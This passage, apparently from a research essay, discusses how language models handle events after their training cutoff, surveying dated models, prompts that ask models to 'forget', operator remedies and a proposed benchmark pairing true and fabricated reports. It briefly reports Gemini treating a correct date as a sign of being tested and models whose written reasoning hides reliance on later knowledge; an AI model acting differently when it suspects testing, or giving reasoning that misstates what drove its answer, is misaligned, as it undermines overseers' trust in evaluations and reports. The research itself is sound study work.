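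Training data that excludes later text can still contain outdated text. Yan and colleagues sorted pages by the date a crawler collected them, and a page collected in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s.

These models are small because dated text is limited and each cutoff date requires more training. The models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion weights and were trained on up to a trillion tokens, and they approach the ordinary Gemma 3 4B on tests of common sense and reading. The loss of ability is much clearer in historical models. In *Chronologic* (2026), human judges rated the writing of Talkie-1930, which was trained on nineteenth- and early twentieth-century text, as more authentic than that of Kimi K3, but Talkie-1930 scored only 22.6 on knowledge questions, while Kimi K3 scored 94.4.

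*TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025) combines six small models, each trained on web pages from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. When a question comes with a date, the system switches off every model whose training period ends after that date and combines the predictions of the others. This reduced errors that relied on later knowledge by up to 15%, but the system scored about 5.6% lower on general tasks than a single model trained on all the text. For a question dated December 2026, the system would switch nothing off, but it would still have no training data from after 2024. A developer could add a model for 2025–2026 without changing the older ones.

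| Method | Relational facts in the tests | What the tests measured |
|---|---|---|
| Year prefix | Nine relations, including heads of government | Recall, and confidence about future years |
| Fine-tuning towards a year | Mixed subjects from Wikipedia tables | Recall |
| Time vectors | None | Text prediction, summaries and classification |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | US presidents | Recall |
| DatedGPT | None | Text prediction, general ability and stock headlines |
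| TiMoE | Mixed subjects whose answers change | Choice between answers from different years |

Only the year prefix was tested on a task close to judging plausibility. None of these experiments tested how a model judges whether a report of a change is true.

### What an operator can add

An operator who can't retrain a model has four main options, and each addresses a different problem. Stating today's date tells the model how long its beliefs have had to go out of date. A list of major changes since the cutoff provides some of the missing facts. Automatic search provides evidence about the specific claim. An instruction not to treat unfamiliar events as fictional is meant to stop the model from assuming that a story is invented because it hasn't seen it before.

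Together, the published prompts for Claude Opus 5 and the Metaculus bots already include the first three in some form. The closest example of the fourth is Anthropic's instruction not to deny that two of its models were suspended in June, but it covers only one event.

Telling a model the date is the easiest remedy and probably the least reliable. The experiments on verb tense showed that a model can repeat the year it is given and still choose tenses that imply a different year. Gemini even treated a correct date as a sign that it was being tested. Models can learn this kind of doubt from examples in supervised fine-tuning.

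To work out how much time has passed, a model also needs its own cutoff date. Pęzik and colleagues list no official cutoff for Amazon's Nova models or for several DeepSeek models, and asking a model for its cutoff is unreliable. A DeepSeek-V3 version from March 2025 answered September 2023, but its measured knowledge extended to July 2024. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, although Anthropic's date was August 2023. The operator should therefore state both the current date and the model's cutoff in the prompt.

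Even a model's official cutoff date can be wrong for a particular subject. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026, *Reading or Remembering?*) searched OLMo-2's training text for documents from the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The latest was from 2 November 2022, about a year before the model's stated cutoff.

A list of changes can cover national leaders quite well. At the rate Burke found, about 45 of the 193 United Nations members would have a new leader after 18 months, and 45 lines fit easily in a prompt, though a list of every mayor would not fit. Each line should also include the date the change took effect, because large models used the end date of an old rule well when the prompt included it.

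Search can supply the names of current mayors, but a request to summarise a notice about bins would not normally trigger it. It would be better for the system to search when a document contradicts the model's memory of something that can change, before the model comments on the contradiction.

The fourth remedy is justified because a model has no memory of either real events after its cutoff or invented ones. Unfamiliarity is equally likely in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it should not change the model's estimate of whether an event is real. But a model given only the instruction "do not assume this is fiction" could accept inventions, so it also needs instructions to consider the source and to search if it can. Nobody seems to have published a test of such instructions.

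### Asking a model to forget

Researchers sometimes test a model's forecasting on past events by telling it to act as if its knowledge ended before those events. The results show how much a stated date controls which knowledge the model uses.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, gave this instruction to three models, including GPT-4o. The models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time when a question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who the US president was, but 19.2% of the time when the later event mattered only indirectly. For example, a model with a real 2018 cutoff would expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it could not know the pandemic would delay them until 2021. Models trained to reason at length did better on the indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 switched 70–72% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 switched 48–53%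 of the time.

The 19.2% depends heavily on the choice of questions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same instruction but kept only questions that every model answered correctly without it. GPT-4o then switched its answer on 57% of the indirect questions, compared with 14% in the earlier study. Some of the original failures may have occurred because the model already gave the older answer without the instruction.

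Asai and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did better on the indirect questions when it first wrote one sentence restating its cutoff and another recalling relevant facts with their dates. Its rate rose from 57% to 74%. Asking it to think step by step instead lowered the rate to 29%, perhaps because the extra reasoning brought up later facts. A similar sentence might help a model with its real cutoff. Before commenting on the council notice, it could write that its information about the town ends in January 2025.

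Their second test used 900 historical events and set the cutoff between zero and nine years before each one. The two added sentences raised the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 72% to 89.5%. But the question was whether an event with a given name had ever occurred, and the only correct answer was "No", so a model that always answered "No" would get a perfect score. A model with a real cutoff should answer that it has no record of the event. The benchmark instead gives credit for the kind of flat denial that ChatGPT gave about Maduro.

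Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested forecasts instead of answers. They told nine models to use only information from before 2023, then asked about events the models had already read about and events that were new to them. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups equally well. The instruction closed only 48% of the accuracy gap on average, and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

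The first group of questions might have been easier, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training text covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training text ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, their scores were similar.

The models' written reasoning gave little sign of the problem. In the models trained to reason, 98.8% of the written reasoning did not refer to later events, yet these models had a larger gap than the others.

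Forgetting requires a model to suppress what it knows, which is harder than using today's date to allow for things it doesn't know. These failures therefore do not prove that stating the date is useless. They do suggest that a model can follow a date when asked about it directly while its other judgments still depend on something else. They also suggest that reasoning which mentions the right date is weak evidence that the date had any effect.

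### A test that would separate the remedies

A fair comparison needs true and fabricated reports that a model can't tell apart by remembering the events. Researchers could start with a dated list of real changes of officeholder from Wikidata, all from well after the last month the model knows about. For each change, they would pick a similar office that did not change hands and write a false report naming a plausible successor. The true and false reports would have the same length, style and date. Alliances and institutions would need separate pairs, and reports about capital cities would serve as a stable comparison.

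Without search, nothing in a well-matched pair shows which report is true, so the model has to rely on the source. In the test, 90% of the reports from official websites could be true, but only half of those from anonymous posts, and the prompt would state these shares. The model would give a probability and could also answer that it could not confirm the report. Graders would count that answer separately from a flat denial.

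The researchers would run the test with all 16 combinations of the four remedies. They would also vary the time between the model's cutoff and the change, for example one, six and 18 months. If the remedies work as intended, they should produce different patterns in the results.

| Remedy | True reports rejected | Fabricated reports accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Today's date and the cutoff | Fewer, especially after a long gap | Slightly more |
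| List of changes | Fewer, but only for listed changes | About the same |
| Automatic search | Fewer | Fewer |
| Instruction not to assume fiction | Fewer, whatever the gap | More, if the model ignores the source |

The test has to count both true reports rejected and fabricated reports accepted. Suppose a model accepts 60 of 100 true reports and 10 of 100 fabricated ones, a difference of 50. With the instruction, it accepts 85 true reports and 35 fabricated ones. The difference is still 50, so the model accepts more reports of both kinds but is no better at telling them apart. If it accepted 90 true reports and 5 fabricated ones with search, the difference would be 85.

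About 300 true reports in each version would usually be enough to detect a fall in wrongful rejections from 30% to 20%. But one election can replace a dozen ministers, and a model that accepts the election result will probably accept every report of a new minister. The 300 reports should therefore come from nearly as many separate events.

The wording of fabricated reports may also reveal that they are false. Arunkumar and colleagues gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2%. Some models whose training text ended before most of the outcomes still reached an AUROC of 0.64, because strong and weak growth cluster in certain periods. The random-guessing score of 0.5 was therefore the wrong baseline. In the proposed test, models like DatedGPT could be given the reports with the sources removed. If models whose training text ended before the events could still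 tell true reports from false ones, the wording would be revealing the answer.

The test should also include indirect tasks, since Gao and colleagues found a large difference between direct and indirect questions. For example, the model could read that a minister has been replaced and then draft an invitation to the ministry. If it accepts the report when asked but addresses the invitation to the old minister, only its stated belief has changed.

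PAVE, the fact-checking test that measures both correction and persistence, is the closest existing benchmark, but it has no fabricated claims about new events and does not vary the elapsed time or the quality of the source. Asai and colleagues vary the elapsed time but not whether the event happened. Faro and colleagues label each wrong answer in their benchmark as past, future or irrelevant, which would help separate stale recall from other errors, but their questions contain no reports to judge. Google DeepMind's 800 prompts about documents from 2026 measure the doubt a model expresses, not whether it uses the new information. Adding fabricated events to PAVE and varying the date and source would probably take the least new work.
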